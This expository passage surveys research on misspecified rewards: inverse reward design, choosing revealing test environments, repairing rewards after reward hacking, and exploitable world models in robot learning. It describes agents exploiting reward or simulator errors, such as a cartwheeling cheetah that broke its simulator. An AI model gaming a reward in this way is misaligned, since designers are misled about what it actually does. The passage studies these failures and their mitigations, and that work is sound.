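In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the training map has none. The robot would behave the same way on that map whatever reward lava had, so its good behaviour there is no evidence that it should ignore lava.

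They express this as a probability. If w is a possible set of true reward weights, the probability that the designer writes the weights v is proportional to

exp(β × the expected true return, under w, of a robot trained on v)

The expectation applies only to the training map. A larger β means the designer makes fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each w given v. The lava weight doesn't affect behaviour on the training map, so the written reward leaves that weight uncertain.

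The robot then plans for the worst plausible reward. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a direct route takes five steps and crosses two lava cells, and a detour takes nine steps. If the lava weight could be −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, the direct route returns −25, −5 or 15, for an average of −5. The detour always returns −9. A robot that maximised the average return would cross the lava, but this one takes the detour because its worst return is −9 rather than −25.

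In simulation, this method entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified terrain as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program could misclassify lava as a target. The new method had a harder inference problem because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw observations that matched behaviour planned on the classified terrain, and estimate how uncertain that reward was. The experiments also used simple grids and rewards that were weighted sums of known features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a pot of gold, so they suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

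### Choosing environments that expose the reward

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) turns that suggestion into a way of choosing tests. Its method keeps a set of possible true rewards that fit the designer's choices so far, and looks for an environment where the designer's response would narrow this set the most. The designer sees what behavior the current reward produces there, revises the reward if necessary, and repeats the process.

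For example, a small and a large penalty for driving near traffic cones may produce the same route on an open road. The routes would differ if a cone stood close to the target lane, because only the car with the larger penalty would keep away from it. More tests on open roads would not reveal which penalty the designer wants.

He and Dragan compared this method with picking roads at random and with picking the most crowded roads, in a simplified task where a car had to merge into the left lane. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than either alternative. Crowding was a poor guide, since one reward caused a crash on a road with only two other cars.

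Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards over four rounds. The new method led to the fewest violations of seven driving rules on roads the experts hadn't seen. All the experts came from the researchers' institution, and the task was much simpler than real traffic.

He and Dragan also argue against choosing test roads only by the number of violations. On some of the roads that experts rated most revealing, the car broke none of the seven rules, though on several of these it narrowly avoided a collision. Hard braking may also be the correct response when an accident is close, so a rule against it would sometimes flag good driving.

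The method can only propose environments that its simulator can generate, and it needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the simulator has no cyclists, or none of the reward's features measures the distance to one, the method can't find a road that shows how the car should behave around cyclists.

### Testing the trained policy's own behaviour

The most direct way to widen a test is to train a policy on the reward, add the policy's trajectories to the test set, and ask a person to rank them. A thorough optimiser finds the bad trajectory among the 1,000 at once, whereas a tester sampling at random would have to examine 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. This procedure would also expose the Mirage reward, which looked nearly perfect on an expert's trajectories.

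After the tester corrects the reward, further training may expose another error. If the reward ranks 50 bad trajectories above the best one, a tester who corrects them one at a time needs 50 rounds of training and correction. The tester can reduce that number by looking for what the first few have in common and correcting that.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee for only two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy. The repaired reward and the true reward don't rank them in opposite orders. This is far weaker than agreement on every policy, but it covers the important decision of whether to replace the reference policy with the new one. The guarantee doesn't carry over to a later version of the reward, which may have a different optimal policy.

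A stronger learning algorithm can also find behaviour that an earlier one missed. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above previous results that it broke the simulator. A designer should therefore repeat this test after changing the algorithm or greatly increasing the amount of training.

### When the robot imagines the result

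Some robots learn partly from a *world model*, a program that predicts what would happen if the robot took certain actions. Training can then exploit errors in the predictions as well as errors in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, even with a correct reward, a world model that doesn't rank all policies in their true order must rank some policy above a better one, unless all policies have equal value in reality or all have equal value in the model.

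The paper also shows when the reversals must be small. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states after any action. No pair of policies can differ by more than ε in one direction in reality and by more than ε in the other direction in the model, provided that

1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

With γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100. To rule out reversals larger than 1, δ must be at most about 0.0001, but to rule out only those larger than 10, it can be about 0.001. Few learned models of camera images are likely to be this accurate, though these limits again describe the worst case.

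In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For each of 384 starting situations in a simulator, they had five short candidate movements, including one existing training example. A world model generated a video of each candidate's likely result, and a learned reward model scored the video. They also ran every candidate in the simulator and gave the actual result an execution score from 0 to 1, based on progress, safety and other qualities.

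In 310 of the 384 situations, the candidate with the highest predicted score was not the existing example. In 219 of these 310 (71%), that candidate had a lower execution score than the example it would have replaced. The average execution score over all situations still rose from 0.444 to 0.460, because the 91 improvements were larger on average than the 219 losses. Of the 142 replacements with a predicted score of at least 0.58, 23 were badly overestimated, with execution scores that were 0.42 or less and at least 0.20 below the prediction.

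This reward model would have failed a strict ranking test, since it put only 58% of pairs in the right order. A version that used recordings of the actual movements ordered 64% of pairs correctly and chose 165 candidates that were worse than the existing example, so the imagined videos account for only part of the problem.

Kong and colleagues then trained a second program, the auditor, to recognise overestimated candidates. Its inputs included the reward model's predictions, their uncertainty and the quality of the imagined video. A candidate could replace the existing example only if its predicted advantage was more than 0.15 and the auditor rated the risk as low enough. This reduced the number of replacements from 310 to 111 and the share that were worse from 71% to 53%, while the average execution score stayed at 0.460.

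The auditor's choices also led to better policies. Robots trained on the existing examples succeeded in 73.3% of simulated trials. The rate was 72.3% with randomly chosen replacements and 74.2% with replacements chosen by predicted reward alone, so the reward model was useful despite its many wrong choices. Adding the minimum advantage raised the rate to 74.8%, and adding the auditor as well raised it to 76.3%.

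Kong and colleagues used recorded videos of a real robot arm to choose one movement from each of 60 sets of five. Choosing by predicted reward alone gave 45 movements that completed the task, and adding the auditor and the minimum advantage raised this to 47. The number that completed the task without a collision or other fault rose more, from 35 to 42. In one set, the movement with the highest predicted reward pushed a block across the line but hit an obstacle. The auditor rejected it, so the training set kept the robot's existing movement, which completed the same push without a collision.
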